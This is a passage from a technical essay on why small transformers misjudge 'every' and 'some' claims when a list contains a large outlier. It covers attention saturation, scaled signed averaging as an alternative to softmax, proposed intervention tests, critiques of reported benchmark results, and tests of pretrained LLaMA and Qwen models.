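Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) raised a different problem in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. A token adds its weight times its value vector to a head's output, so a token with a large weight and a short vector may contribute little. They found that heads in BERT, a language model from Google, often gave large weights to separator tokens whose vectors were short. They therefore recommended measuring the length of the weighted vector.

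For the quantifier models, the attention map could mislead in the opposite direction, by understating the contribution of a large input. In a first layer without normalisation, the value vector for 70 is 35 times as long as the one for −2. A weight of 0.02 on the 70 then adds as much as a weight of 0.70 on the −2, although the first cell would be dark blue and the second close to yellow. If a layer normalises its input, the vectors differ much less in length, and the colours show each input's contribution more accurately. This probably applies to the published map, which comes from the last layer, so its weight on the 70 is likely to reflect that input's share of the head's output fairly well.

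But no attention map includes the residual connection, which in the opening example carries the vector of the 70 itself past the head.

### When attending to the largest number is correct

Some tasks require concentrated attention. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out a network's procedure from its weights. The study's main models had one attention head and no feedforward blocks, and each list contained four whole numbers from a fixed set of 64.

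In these models, the head gives larger numbers more attention, and its value vectors make the number with the most attention the most likely output. A map for the list 5, 12, 9, 60 might look much like the Toulouse map, with nearly all the weight on the last and largest number, but here that pattern would be a sign that the model was working properly.

Gross and colleagues used the model's weights, rather than attention maps, to prove lower limits on its accuracy over all possible lists. With 64 numbers and four places, there are about 16.8 million lists. A computer can test every one, but the researchers looked for shorter proofs that use the model's structure. Such a proof has to establish, for example, how much more attention a larger number gets than a smaller one for every possible last number, and whether that is enough to produce the right output. It therefore covers lists that start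 with the largest number as well as lists that end with it.

A complete proof would be much harder for the Toulouse models, which have 12 layers and accept any real number. The first layer is easier to analyse. If attention there receives raw embeddings, anyone with the trained weights could calculate the number a for each of the eight heads and see which heads give a 70 more attention and which give it less. If the network normalises first, they could instead calculate the highest logit that a very large number can reach. Either calculation would test the claim that a large number inevitably attracts attention, though it would not explain the final answer.

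### Four tests of the cause

Three explanations of the error at 70 remain. The *weight explanation* is that softmax gives nearly all of the attention weight to the number with the largest magnitude. The *length explanation* is that the 70 has such a long value vector that it dominates a head's output even at an ordinary attention weight. The *last-number explanation* is that the 70 determines the score through its own vector, which the residual connections carry past attention. Two changes to the prompt and two inside the running model would distinguish these explanations.

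The prompt (1, True, 70, True, −2, False, 3) uses the same four numbers and the claim "every", but moves the outlier, 70, away from the end. The correct answer is False. The weight and length explanations both predict True, because the 70 still dominates a head's output. The last-number explanation predicts False, because the list now ends in an ordinary number. An attention map for this prompt would show whether the attention weight is on the 70 or still on the last token.

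A correct answer here wouldn't refute the weight explanation by itself. In the head with a = 0.01, the 70 gets only about 73 per cent of the weight when 3 comes last, even without the labels. An early outlier would have to be about 1,600 to reach the logit that 70 has in last place. Researchers should therefore try several sizes and see whether the answer changes.

Making the outlier negative can mislead the model only on "some" claims, so the test uses one of those, for example with (1, True, −70, True, −2). The correct answer is True because of the 1. The weight and length explanations predict False. The last-number explanation predicts True, because −2 is an ordinary number and the model can keep the previous verdict. The model would also answer True if attention selected the highest signed value instead of the largest magnitude, because that value is the 1.

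Replacing the final −2 with 2 would also test the product formula. Heads with positive a attend to the −70 only when the last number is also negative, so if they cause the error, this change should remove it. A head that selected by magnitude would attend to the −70 in both cases.

**Capping the logit.** This test uses the original prompt, (1, True, −2, False, 3, False, 70). While the model processes the last position, researchers lower the logit of the 70 in each head to the highest logit among the other tokens. They leave the value vectors and residual connections unchanged. The answer should change to False if the weight explanation is correct, but remain True under the other two explanations.

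The head with a = 0.01 shows why the length explanation leads to a different prediction. Without the labels, the cap lowers the logit of the 70 from 49 to 2.1, and the 70 then gets 44 per cent of the weight, the same as the 3. The head's output is still about 32, because the other numbers are too small to offset 44 per cent of 70.

Capping one logit is a more precise change than raising the temperature, which flattened all the attention weights at once in the experiments on straight lines. The cap leaves the order of the other weights unchanged, but it could still disturb the model in ways unrelated to the outlier, so researchers should apply the same cap to the last token of ordinary lists and check that the answers stay correct.

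**Swapping the value vectors.** The prompt is again (1, True, −2, False, 3, False, 70), but this time researchers leave the attention weights as the model computed them. They run the model a second time with 0.5 instead of 70 and save that token's value vectors from every head and layer. They then replace the 70's value vectors with these. The length explanation predicts False, because the inserted vectors are of ordinary length and the other tokens affect the answer again. The weight explanation predicts True, because the heads still attend almost entirely to one positive number. The last-number explanation also predicts True, because the residual connections still carry the 70.

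| Test | Correct answer | Weight explanation | Length explanation | Last-number explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the 70 forward, "every" | False | True | True | False |
| Early −70, "some" | True | False | False | True |
| Cap the logit of the 70, "every" | False | False | True | True |
| Swap the value vector of the 70, "every" | False | True | False | True |

Each explanation predicts a different set of answers. *SSA* reports none of these tests for "every" or "some". The first two need only a trained model and new prompts. The group has released its code, so others could train a model and run all four tests.

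More than one mechanism may cause the error. If the answer stayed True after the cap and also after the swap, the last number's own vector might be enough to cause the error, even if attention was saturated as well. Researchers could then make both changes together and, one layer at a time, replace the residual vector at the last position with the one from the run that ends in 0.5. The layer at which the answer changes to False would show where the 70 begins to determine the answer.

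## Changing the scoring function, the data or the supervision

Researchers can also look for the cause of an error by changing one part of the training and seeing whether the error remains. Naim and colleagues replaced softmax with a function whose weights grow more slowly, and in other runs they trained models on a wider range of numbers. Barman and colleagues trained models to write out the truth value after each number. Each change reduced some errors, but the researchers report that failures remained with each one.

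### Scaled signed averaging

*Scaled signed averaging*, or SSA, leaves queries, keys and values as they are and changes only the function that turns logits into weights. Softmax gives a token with logit x the raw score eˣ. SSA instead uses

$$f(x)=(1+b|x|)^{\operatorname{sgn}(x)\,n},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{f(s_i)}{\sum_k f(s_k)}$$

Here sgn(x) is 1 for a positive logit and −1 for a negative one, b is a positive number and n is at least 1. A positive logit therefore scores (1 + bx)ⁿ, and a negative one scores 1/(1 + b|x|)ⁿ. Like the exponential, f is always positive, rises with x and equals 1 at x = 0, but for large logits it grows only as a power of x.

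Suppose that a head covers four tokens with logits 2, 2, 2 and 10. With b = 1 and n = 2, the weights are:

| Logit | Softmax score | Softmax weight | SSA score | SSA weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (each of three tokens) | 7.4 | 0.0003 | 9 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 0.999 | 121 | 0.82 |

Under softmax the three smaller logits share 0.1 per cent of the weight, and under SSA they share 18 per cent.

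With b = 1 and n = 2, SSA separates logits close to zero more sharply than softmax does, and flattens differences only among large ones. The relative growth rate of its score, f′(x)/f(x), is nb/(1 + b|x|), which is 2 at a logit of 0, 1 at a logit of 1 and 0.18 at a logit of 10. For softmax, the rate is always 1.

In the final paper, each head has its own learned b and n, which adds 192 parameters to a model with 22.5 million. Only n gives a head new abilities, because b always multiplies the logit, so Q or K could absorb it, just as they can absorb the division by √dₖ. If b is 1/m and n is m, the score approaches eˣ as m grows, so training could bring a head close to softmax. The group doesn't report which values of n its quantifier models learned.

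Unlike softmax, SSA depends on the values of the logits as well as the gaps between them. With logits of 0, 0, 0 and 8, which have the same gap as those in the table, SSA gives the largest a weight of 0.96. With logits of 20, 20, 20 and 28, it gives the largest a weight of 0.39. Softmax gives the largest 0.999 for both of these sets and for the one in the table.

This matters for the search procedure, in which a head picks out a counterexample by giving it a high logit. With a logit of 6 for the counterexample and 0 for all other tokens, SSA's slower growth is a handicap:

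| Tokens | Softmax, 6 against 0 | SSA, 6 against 0 | SSA, 3 against −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.56 |

In the last column, the gap is still 6 but is centred on zero, which recovers most of the lost weight at 40 tokens. An SSA head can therefore still search fairly well if it learns to give irrelevant tokens negative logits. It could also learn a larger n, but it would then saturate sooner.

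### What the theorems cover

Naim and colleagues prove two theorems that compare SSA with softmax at any fixed temperature. Both assume that all logits are positive.

One theorem multiplies all logits by the same factor λ. If one logit is larger than the rest, softmax gives it all the weight as λ grows without bound. Under SSA, the weight of a token with original logit rᵢ instead approaches

$$\frac{r_i^{\,n}}{\sum_j r_j^{\,n}}$$

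For the logits 2, 2, 2 and 10 with n = 2, the largest weight rises from 0.82 towards 100/112 (about 0.89) as λ grows, but never reaches it.

The other theorem raises a single logit ρ while the remaining k − 1 logits stay at or below 1. Under softmax with temperature τ, the weight left for the others is at most (k − 1)e^(−(ρ−1)/τ), so it falls exponentially. Under SSA it falls in proportion to 1/ρⁿ. With three other tokens at a logit of 1, and with b = 1, n = 2 and τ = 1, the weight left for all three together is:

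| Largest logit | Softmax | SSA |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.09 |
| 100 | about 3 × 10⁻⁴³ | 0.001 |

SSA also collapses onto one token when a single logit keeps growing, but far more slowly than softmax. The final paper accurately concludes that SSA delays collapse. The revised version goes further and claims to prove that SSA cannot collapse if all logits lie between −M and M, a claim the final paper omits. The bound is correct but weak. For M = 10 and four tokens, with b = 1 and n = 2, it allows a weight of 0.9998. Softmax weights also stay below 1 when the logits are bounded, so this doesn't distinguish the two functions.

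In a first layer without normalisation, the theorems correspond to the two ways of testing the models, scaling up a whole list and ending a list with one outlier. But the theorems assume positive logits, and in a head with positive a, a negative number has a negative logit whenever the last number is positive. So they don't cover the weight of the counterexample, which is an important case.

The simplified head with a = 0.01 shows how much this matters. For the opening example without labels, the logits of 1, −2, 3 and 70 were 0.7, −1.4, 2.1 and 49. With b = 1, SSA gives these weights:

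| n | Weight of −2 | Weight of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.005 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.0007 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.00007 | 0.995 |

SSA would hardly help this head. Even at n = 1.1, the output is about 65, because the 70 has both most of the weight and the longest value vector. So changing the scoring function alone can't make the −2 outweigh the 70 in a first layer that receives raw embeddings. If SSA helps with a 70 in last place, it probably does so where normalisation keeps the logits within a moderate range. There, a gap like the one between logits 2 and 10 in the example saturates softmax but not SSA.

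### SSA on "every" and "some"

Naim and colleagues trained their 12-layer model with SSA on the same kind of data as before. They report that it made far fewer errors on "every", with lower error over a wider range of list lengths and number sizes, and that it also improved on "some". In the August 2025 version, they call the gain dramatic. As with softmax, they present heatmaps but no error rates.

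The model may not need to search the list for a counterexample, because it can use the last label in the prompt. SSA may make it easier to keep doing so when the numbers are large, which could explain an improvement on longer lists. Such an improvement would be unexpected if the model relied on search, because SSA makes a lone counterexample harder to find in a long list unless training compensates.

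On long random lists, fewer errors on "every" mean that the SSA model wrongly outputs True less often. It could do this by finding the counterexample, copying the previous label, or outputting False for every long list. Testing it on balanced lists would show whether it always outputs False.

The group doesn't report the SSA model's answer to the opening example or show an attention map for it. Such a map would directly test the saturation account. If the SSA model answered False while its heads still gave nearly all their weight to the 70, concentrated attention alone couldn't explain the softmax model's error.

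### Other scoring functions

Naim and colleagues also tried thirteen alternatives to softmax and report that none consistently improved on it. They publish figures only for the straight-line task. In that comparison, the inputs have a standard deviation of 1, as in training, and only the slope and intercept come from wider distributions. The figures therefore don't show how any alternative handles an unusually large input.

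The final paper's table of errors has no row for SSA, although its text refers to the table as evidence that SSA beats the rest. The August 2025 version includes the row. Below are the mean squared errors from both, together with the errors that the group published elsewhere for a softmax model of the same size:

| Scoring function | Standard deviation of a and b: 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
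| SSA | 0.00004 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 8.5 |
| Softmax, in this comparison | 0.00008 | 0.006 | 1.62 | 45.35 |
| Half softmax, half averaging | 0.00007 | 0.30 | 2.91 | 60.03 |
| Softmax, temperature 10 | 0.0001 | 0.29 | 2.98 | 68.81 |
| Four functions, two heads each | 0.00005 | 0.34 | 3.18 | 70.33 |
| Softmax, published separately | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| Softmax, trainable temperature | 0.00007 | 0.33 | 3.21 | 78.02 |
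| Sparsemax | 0.0002 | 0.28 | 3.07 | 78.16 |
| Linear attention | 0.0001 | 0.30 | 3.84 | 79.06 |
| SA-Softmax | 0.00006 | 0.37 | 3.83 | 80.31 |
| Entmax | 0.0001 | 0.27 | 2.78 | 81.74 |
| CosFormer | 0.0002 | 0.43 | 5.10 | 91.02 |
| Softmax, temperature 5 | 0.0003 | 0.81 | 7.37 | 103.71 |

Temperatures of 20, 50 and 100 gave errors between 73 and 81 in the widest range.

Most alternatives look worse than softmax if the baseline is 45.35, but about as good if it is 73.5. The difference between the baselines is even clearer at a standard deviation of 3, where the softmax model in this comparison has an error of 0.006 and the separately published one has 0.3, like nearly all the alternatives. The two leading rows, SSA and softmax, may come from a different training set-up or from the best of several runs. The August 2025 version does describe the SSA result as coming from "our best" model.

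In the widest range, SSA's error is less than a fifth of the better softmax figure and about 4 per cent of the error from always predicting zero. But it still rises steeply, from 0.02 at a standard deviation of 5 to 8.5 at 10. Naim and colleagues acknowledge that SSA still performs poorly when both the inputs and the functions are far from those in training.

Several of the alternatives were unlikely to help. Training can undo a fixed temperature by making Q or K larger, and a trainable temperature adds nothing either. Six of the thirteen alternatives are therefore softmax in another form, and they differ only in how training went. Their errors in the widest range run from 68.81 to 103.71, which suggests a gap of twenty or thirty between two rows means little.

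*Sparsemax* uses the set of weights closest to the logits and can set some weights to exactly zero. It gives a token all the weight once its logit leads by 1, whereas softmax always leaves some weight on the other tokens. *Entmax* is a family of functions between softmax and sparsemax. In its common middle setting, a token needs a lead of 2 to get all the weight. Both saturate more completely than softmax, so their poor results are consistent with saturation being the problem.

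Other alternatives should have reduced saturation, so their failure is harder to reconcile with that view. *Linear attention* drops the exponential and usually builds weights from plain products of transformed queries and keys. *CosFormer* also drops the exponential and adds a cosine factor that depends on the distance between tokens. In one of the mixed designs, half of the heads averaged all tokens equally, so those heads couldn't saturate. The other assigned two heads each to tanh, averaging, ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) and squaring. None of these performed nearly as well as SSA, so spreading attention more widely is not enough, at least for straight lines. *SA-Softmax* is less relevant here because it multiplies the softmax weights by the logits to improve training in deep networks.

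### SSA as evidence about the cause

Replacing one component and retraining is an intervention, so the improvement under SSA is better evidence against softmax than the attention map is. If the scoring function played no part in the failure, changing it should have made no difference beyond the usual variation between training runs. On straight lines, the difference is much larger than the variation among the temperature models. The heatmaps for "every" and "some" don't allow this comparison.

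Retraining also changes more than the scoring function. Every parameter of the SSA model can end up with a different value, and the model may have learned a different procedure. For example, it might rely more on the previous label, or its attention layers might add larger vectors to the final position, making the last number's own vector less dominant. The error at 70 could then disappear even if saturation had not caused it.

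SSA can't completely remove that last source of error, because the earlier result for GPT-2-style networks holds for any non-negative weights that sum to 1. A large enough last number still determines the answer, and SSA may only increase how large that number must be.

The improvement makes it likely that the scoring function contributes to the failure, but does not show that it does so through saturation. Capping the logit of the 70 in a trained softmax model would test the role of saturation more directly, because it would leave all the parameters unchanged.

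### SSA in language models

Naim and colleagues also tested SSA on ordinary text. They trained two language models with 114 million parameters on FineWeb, a collection of web pages, one with SSA and one with softmax. They compared the models by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between. SSA reached 19.73 and softmax 21.86. On Wikipedia text, the figures were 22.07 and 24.58.

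These models are small by current standards, with only one for each scoring function. The group describes the training data as 10 billion tokens, but 22,000 steps at about 131,000 tokens each come to about 2.9 billion. The learning rate was scheduled to fall over the full 10 billion, so training apparently stopped early. SSA may therefore have learned faster at first without being better after full training.

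The softmax baseline also looks weak. The gap is much smaller in the revised version of the paper, which uses slightly larger models trained for 50,000 steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent on school science questions (ARC-Easy), choosing the right ending for a text (HellaSwag) and yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), without worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | Revised version, softmax | Revised version, SSA | Final paper, softmax | Final paper, SSA |
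|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 45.5 | 47.9 | 29.3 | 53.9 |
| HellaSwag | 29.2 | 29.5 | 25.5 | 32.8 |
| BoolQ | 60.2 | 61.1 | 37.8 | 56.2 |

HellaSwag has four options per question, so chance is 25%, and the final paper's softmax model scores barely above that. On BoolQ, where the questions are yes/no, it scores below 50%. Much of SSA's apparent advantage may therefore come from being compared with a softmax model that had learned very little.

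The group's grammar tests are mixed too. They used BabyBERTa, a small model trained on speech to children, which reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next word. The August 2025 version reports 17 tests, while the final paper shows 12 of them and two SSA settings, n = 1.5 and n = 2. On all five omitted tests, softmax beat both of these settings. The omissions change the averages:

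| Tests | Softmax | SSA, n = 1.5 | SSA, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 in the final paper | 69.7 | 74.2 | 71.4 |
| All 17 | 73.0 | 74.9 | 72.5 |

With all the tests included, the lead of n = 1.5 shrinks from 4.5 points to 1.9, and n = 2 falls slightly behind softmax. On a stricter measure in the August 2025 version, n = 1.5 still leads by about 1 point, but n = 2 trails by more than 5.

All of these results come from the group that designed SSA. An independent replication would be most useful on the quantifier task, with several training runs for each scoring function and error rates for each outlier size.

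### Training on larger numbers

If the model fails because Q and K were never trained on values like 70, training on larger numbers should help. In the two earlier versions of the paper, though not in the final one, Naim and colleagues report that models trained on numbers with a standard deviation of 10 or 100 did better on deviant sequences. However, these models were less accurate on small numbers, and they all got worse again once the outliers were large enough.

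The improvement fits the explanation that the model fails because the inputs are unlike those it was trained on. In the simplified head with a = 0.01, the last number's logit led by 4 once that number reached about 21. If the training numbers are ten times as large and a is reduced to match, its logit leads by 4 only once the number reaches about 210, when the others are at most 20.

But the same result would follow if the last number's own vector were responsible. A model trained on larger numbers could also learn to give the rest of the list more influence over the final score, so it would take a larger last number to override it. The experiment is evidence that the training range matters, but it doesn't show that the failure occurs in attention.

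Attention plausibly explains the loss of accuracy on small numbers. In the August 2025 version, the group notes that softmax treats all small values alike once Q and K have small weights. In the worked example with 0.5, −1 and 1.5, reducing a from 0.5 to 0.005 brings each attention weight within half a percentage point of one third, so the head hardly distinguishes the numbers.

The training objective may also contribute. The group reports the loss of accuracy in squared errors, so it probably refers to the straight-line task. In that task, a relative error of 1 per cent produces a squared error 10,000 times as large for a correct value of 100 as for a correct value of 1. Training on wide ranges therefore favours accuracy on large values, whatever the scoring function. Small inputs also become rare. At a standard deviation of 100, only 1.6 per cent of inputs lie between −2 and 2. The penalty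 for "every" and "some" doesn't grow with the size of the numbers, so accuracy might suffer less on those tasks. Mixing small and large ranges in training might also reduce the loss of accuracy, but none of the versions reports such a test.

### Training on the running truth value

In October 2026, Barman and colleagues published an experiment that changed the supervision. Besides prompting a pretrained model with the rule for "every", they trained small models to carry it out step by step. With *trace supervision*, the model reads the whole list and then writes a line for each number, giving the truth value before it, the number itself and the truth value after it. For the list 4, 9, −2, 7 the trace contains:

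| Truth value before | Number read | Truth value after |
|---|---|---|
| True | 4 | True |
| True | 9 | True |
| True | −2 | False |
| False | 7 | False |

The model then writes the four verdicts True, True, False, False as its answer. With *final-answer supervision*, it writes these verdicts directly after the list. The experiment trained four models, pairing each kind of supervision with both softmax and SSA. Each had 8 layers and trained for 4,000 steps on batches of 64 lists, or 256,000 lists in all.

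The training lists had 1 to 40 numbers. In 20 per cent of them all numbers were positive, and in the others the first negative number was equally likely to be at any position. This keeps the verdict from almost always becoming False within the first few numbers, as it did in the earlier random lists. In a list of 40, a model now has to check signs at about 24 positions on average instead of two, and a model that always answers False gets 59 per cent of the running verdicts wrong. The prompt also no longer includes correct labels among the numbers.

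The researchers tested lists of 10 to 100 numbers. They report that models with trace supervision applied the rule correctly to longer lists than models trained only on answers, but that accuracy still collapsed at some length. They show the results in a graph, and in the text they give neither accuracy figures nor a conclusion about SSA and softmax.

An abrupt collapse probably means that individual steps become unreliable beyond the training length. Rare, independent mistakes would cause a more gradual decline. If each step were correct 99 per cent of the time, a model would complete 67 per cent of lists of 40 without a mistake and 37 per cent of lists of 100. The update rule is equally simple at every step, but the model also has to find the right number to read next, which in a list of 100 may be at a position where it never saw a number in training.

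Traces also make the sequences much longer. A list of 40 with its trace and answer takes 365 tokens, and a list of 100 takes 905, close to the models' limit of 1,024. Traces helped despite this length, which counts in their favour. However, they also gave the models more to learn from. For a list of 40, the training penalty applies to about 320 tokens with a trace and about 40 without. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the extra training signal and the extra computation before the answer, not from the step-by-step rule itself. A control with equally long but uninformative traces would help separate these effects.

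The experiment tests length but not numerical outliers. The inputs are whole numbers from −99 to 99, excluding zero, and each has its own token and learned vector. The number 70 is as common in training as 3, and its vector doesn't need a larger norm. This design removes the problem in the opening example, but the model can't process a number that has no token.

Barman and colleagues built a number encoder that would avoid this restriction, but they used it only for addition. It combines repeating patterns for the digits with a separate vector for the sign and the logarithm of the number's size. The size term is log₁₀(|x| + 1), which is 0.60 for 3 and 1.85 for 70, so a number 23 times as large gets a size term only about three times as large. The sign stays available however large the number is, and "every" and "some" require only the sign.

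## Quantifier tests on pretrained language models

The small Toulouse models receive each number as a vector whose length grows with the number. Pretrained language models read numbers as text, so testing them can show whether the failure at 70 depends on the small models' form of input. Naim and colleagues gave their quantifier task to two of Meta's openly available LLaMA models, LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and LLaMA 3.3 with 70 billion. Both failed on long lists, and the researchers conclude that "the failure is not a matter of scale". But the small models failed on large numbers, where the LLaMA results are much more mixed.

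### The LLaMA tests

The prompt states the rule for "every" or "some", gives five worked examples and then presents a new list. The model must return all the running verdicts at once, as a list of Trues and Falses, without explanations or Python code. Unlike the small models, LLaMA gets no correct labels between the numbers. It can read the verdicts it has already written, including the most recent one, but it has to work out which number comes next.

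Each worked example lists five to seven numbers, all from −10 to 10. All five "every" examples end in False because each list includes at least one number that is not positive.

The group also fine-tuned the 8B model, training it further on this task with *LoRA*, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. It trained the model on 26,000 random lists of 1 to 40 numbers with a standard deviation of 1, going through them twice. The small models had been trained on 32 million lists.

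| Model | Larger numbers | Lists longer than those in training or in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, trained from scratch | Fails | Succeeds on ordinary numbers |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, five examples | Fails | Fails |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Succeeds | Fails |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B, prompted | Better than the prompted 8B model | Fails |

These are the group's verbal descriptions. As with the small models, the paper shows heatmaps and prints no error rates, but these heatmaps are based on much less data. Naim and colleagues planned to cover 600 combinations of list length and standard deviation for each task, but they write that they could run only a few test batches. With so few lists, a single heatmap cell is weak evidence. A model that fails on 20 per cent of lists, for instance, still has a 33 per cent chance of getting five in a row right.

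The tests also contain no outlier like the one in the opening example. The published LLaMA heatmaps stop at a standard deviation of 10, where the largest magnitude in a list of 200 numbers is typically about 30 and a 70 practically never occurs. As in the small models' heatmaps, all the numbers in a list grow together as the standard deviation increases.

### What the results say about scale

The 8B model was fine-tuned only on lists of ordinary numbers, like those used to train the small models, yet it handled larger numbers. Its weakness was long lists, which the small models had handled well. Describing both results as one failure that persists "regardless of scale" hides these opposite strengths.

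The comparison can't isolate the effect of scale, because the fine-tuned 8B model differs from the small models in pretraining, input format and answer format as well as size. The larger of the two prompted models did better on large numbers, but they also differ in version. The prompted and fine-tuned 8B models are the same size, so the fine-tuned model's gain on large numbers must come from the fine-tuning or the changed test format.

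Models may fail on long lists because they write the wrong number of verdicts, not because they misunderstand "every". In a random list, the first number that isn't positive comes at the second position on average, and from there on every verdict is False. For a list of 200 numbers, a typical correct answer is therefore one or two Trues followed by almost 200 Falses. A model that understands the rule can still lose count and write 190 or 210 verdicts. Naim and colleagues don't say how they scored answers of the wrong length. If the fine-tuned model also had to write out all the verdicts, it may have stopped too early, because it had never produced more than 40 in training. Asking for only the last verdict would remove this problem.

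However, a one-word answer would need balanced lists. If the 26,000 fine-tuning lists were spread evenly over lengths from 1 to 40, the expected number of entirely positive lists with more than ten numbers would be less than one. As with the small models, always answering False to a long list would then fit the training data almost perfectly.

On the straight-line task, too, the larger model's errors follow a different pattern. The prompted 70B model had a mean squared error of 18.21 when the slope and intercept had a standard deviation of 5, and 48.02 when it was 10. Always predicting zero would give expected errors of 50 and 200, so the model's errors were about 36 and 24 per cent of that baseline. For the small softmax model in the same comparison, the percentage rose from 3 to 23. The 70B model was less accurate throughout, as Naim and colleagues say, but its relative error didn't grow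 with the size of the coefficients. The fine-tuned 8B model couldn't be compared because it returned lists of several values where the task called for one.

### Numbers as text

A language model splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and looks up a vector for each, learned from training on text. Nothing in this procedure requires the vector for "70" to be 23 times as long as the vector for "3". The argument that a large number must have a long vector, and must therefore saturate attention, depends on the small models' linear embedding, so it doesn't apply to language models.

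Text also makes a number's sign easier to find. Both −3 and −70 begin with a minus sign, so a model can check "every number is positive" by looking for a minus sign or a zero, without representing how large any number is. The task then resembles recognising strings that consist only of 1s, where the difficulty comes from the string's length.

Barman and colleagues discuss research on how language models represent numbers internally. Several studies suggest that they often use periodic features, which record a number's position within a repeating cycle of, say, 10 or 100. For a period T, such a feature consists of the pair

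$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi x}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{T}\right)$$

and its length is always 1, because the squares of a cosine and a sine of the same angle sum to 1. With the periods 10 and 100 together, 3 and 70 both have a vector of length √2. The vectors point in different directions, so the model can tell the numbers apart.

Barman and colleagues found periodic information about numbers in a version of LLaMA 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned to add. They trained a linear probe on the model's internal vector at the point where the answer begins. The probe recovered the last digit of the first number in 87.0 per cent of cases and of the second in 98.1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent by chance. The result doesn't rule out that another part of the vector grows with the number.

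The token lengths that Naim and colleagues plotted for OpenWebText don't settle this either. They used GPT-2's tokenizer and plotted how many tokens have vectors of each length. Vector lengths vary in ordinary language, so unequal lengths are not peculiar to the linear embedding. But the plot doesn't identify the tokens, so large numerals may or may not be among the long ones. Its logarithmic scale for the counts also makes a few exceptional tokens easy to see beside thousands of ordinary ones. The plot is also for a different model and doesn't show how much attention the long vectors receive. Plotting the vector length of each numeral in LLaMA's vocabulary against its value would be a more direct check.

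Large numbers can still cause errors in pretrained models for other reasons. Barman and colleagues took 214 pairs of school word problems and had models write a formula for the first problem in each pair, then apply it to the second. With ordinary quantities, LLaMA 3.1 70B got 59.3 per cent of the second problems right. When the largest quantity had 13 digits, the model got only 2.3 per cent right, although it still wrote a correct formula more than 85 per cent of the time. We can infer little about "every" and "some" from this decline, because exact arithmetic uses every digit of a number, whereas its sign can be determined without any of them.

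### The scanning rule in the prompt

Barman and colleagues also tested whether a pretrained model does better when the prompt contains a procedure. They asked the instruction-tuned LLaMA 3.1 70B whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One prompt gave only the task, and the other added the left-to-right scan that switches to False at the first counterexample.

The rule improved accuracy on short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew. Barman and colleagues conclude that a model can have a description of a rule and still not apply it reliably. Their results fit that conclusion, but the size of the effect is unclear because the paper gives no accuracy for any list length. It cites two appendices for quantification, but one restates the scanning rule and the other covers only addition.

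It is also unclear whether the model had to write one verdict or a list of them. The question calls for a single yes or no, but the rule in the appendix tells the model to predict False for all remaining positions, which suggests a list. This affects how to interpret the collapse, because an exact-match score counts a whole list of verdicts as wrong if one is wrong or missing. A model with 99.5 per cent accuracy on each verdict, and independent mistakes, would get every verdict right for 90 per cent of lists of 20 numbers and 37 per cent of lists of 200. A collapse on single yes-or-no answers would be stronger evidence that the model had lost track of the numbers in the list.

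The same paper reports a more detailed test of rule-following, on addition. The prompt gives a procedure for adding two numbers one column at a time, from right to left, carrying a 1 when needed. The model has to update the carry at each step. Like the running verdict for "every", the carry has two possible values, but it can switch back and forth between them, which the verdict cannot. The researchers asked for every intermediate state as well as the final sum, with 100 problems at each length.

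| Digits in each number | Qwen3-32B | LLaMA 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 82% |
| 35 | 39% | 0% |

These are the shares of correct final sums; the intermediate states were correct much less often. At five digits, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gave 90 correct sums but followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those cases. Over all lengths, the carry it wrote down was right in 49.4 per cent of steps, about as often as a constant guess. In one example, it recorded a string of zeros as the partial result but still gave the right sum. The model evidently found many of its answers by some means other than the steps it wrote.

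A correct answer to an "every" question is equally weak evidence that a model has scanned the list. As in the addition test, one can check by asking the model for the truth value after each number and comparing its sequence of answers with the correct one. Qwen3-32B ran with its reasoning mode disabled, and LLaMA 3.1 has no such mode, so neither result shows how models that reason at length before answering would do.

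### One wrong coordinate among many

Another experiment by Barman and colleagues comes closer to a balanced test of "every", though its subject is geometry. One question is whether three points in d-dimensional space lie on a straight line. They do only if every one of the d coordinates changes in the same proportion from one point to the next, so a single coordinate that breaks the proportion is a counterexample. The prompt contains the rule and an instruction to do the calculation.

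Half of the experiment's 500 problems have the answer yes and half have the answer no. The researchers made the "no" problems by changing one coordinate or scaling one point. Always giving the same answer therefore scores only 50 per cent, unlike on random number lists.

Two of the ten problem types ranged from 4 to 4,096 dimensions. Over that range, LLaMA 3.1 70B's score fell from 95 to 55 per cent, with 20 problems at each size. OLMo 2 32B, another open model, fell from 55 to 5 per cent. The paper calls these scores exact match, but it also reports that OLMo's exact match stayed at 50 per cent throughout. The falling scores are therefore probably the stricter measure, which counts a correct answer only if the calculation behind it is also correct.

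If so, OLMo would still answer half of the problems correctly at 4,096 dimensions, the same score as always giving one answer, with almost no sound calculations behind its answers. Across all 500 problems, OLMo answered 57.4 per cent correctly, but only 17.6 per cent with a correct derivation. LLaMA 3.1 70B answered 80.0 per cent correctly, and 69.0 per cent with a correct derivation.

However, some prompts list fewer coordinates than there are dimensions because they leave out the zeros. In one printed example with 16 dimensions, each point has four listed coordinates. The model also has to work with ratios, which is harder than reading a sign. The test shows that pretrained models can fail to apply a stated "every" rule as the problem grows, but it doesn't show how many items they can check before they fail.

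### Sentences about a described situation

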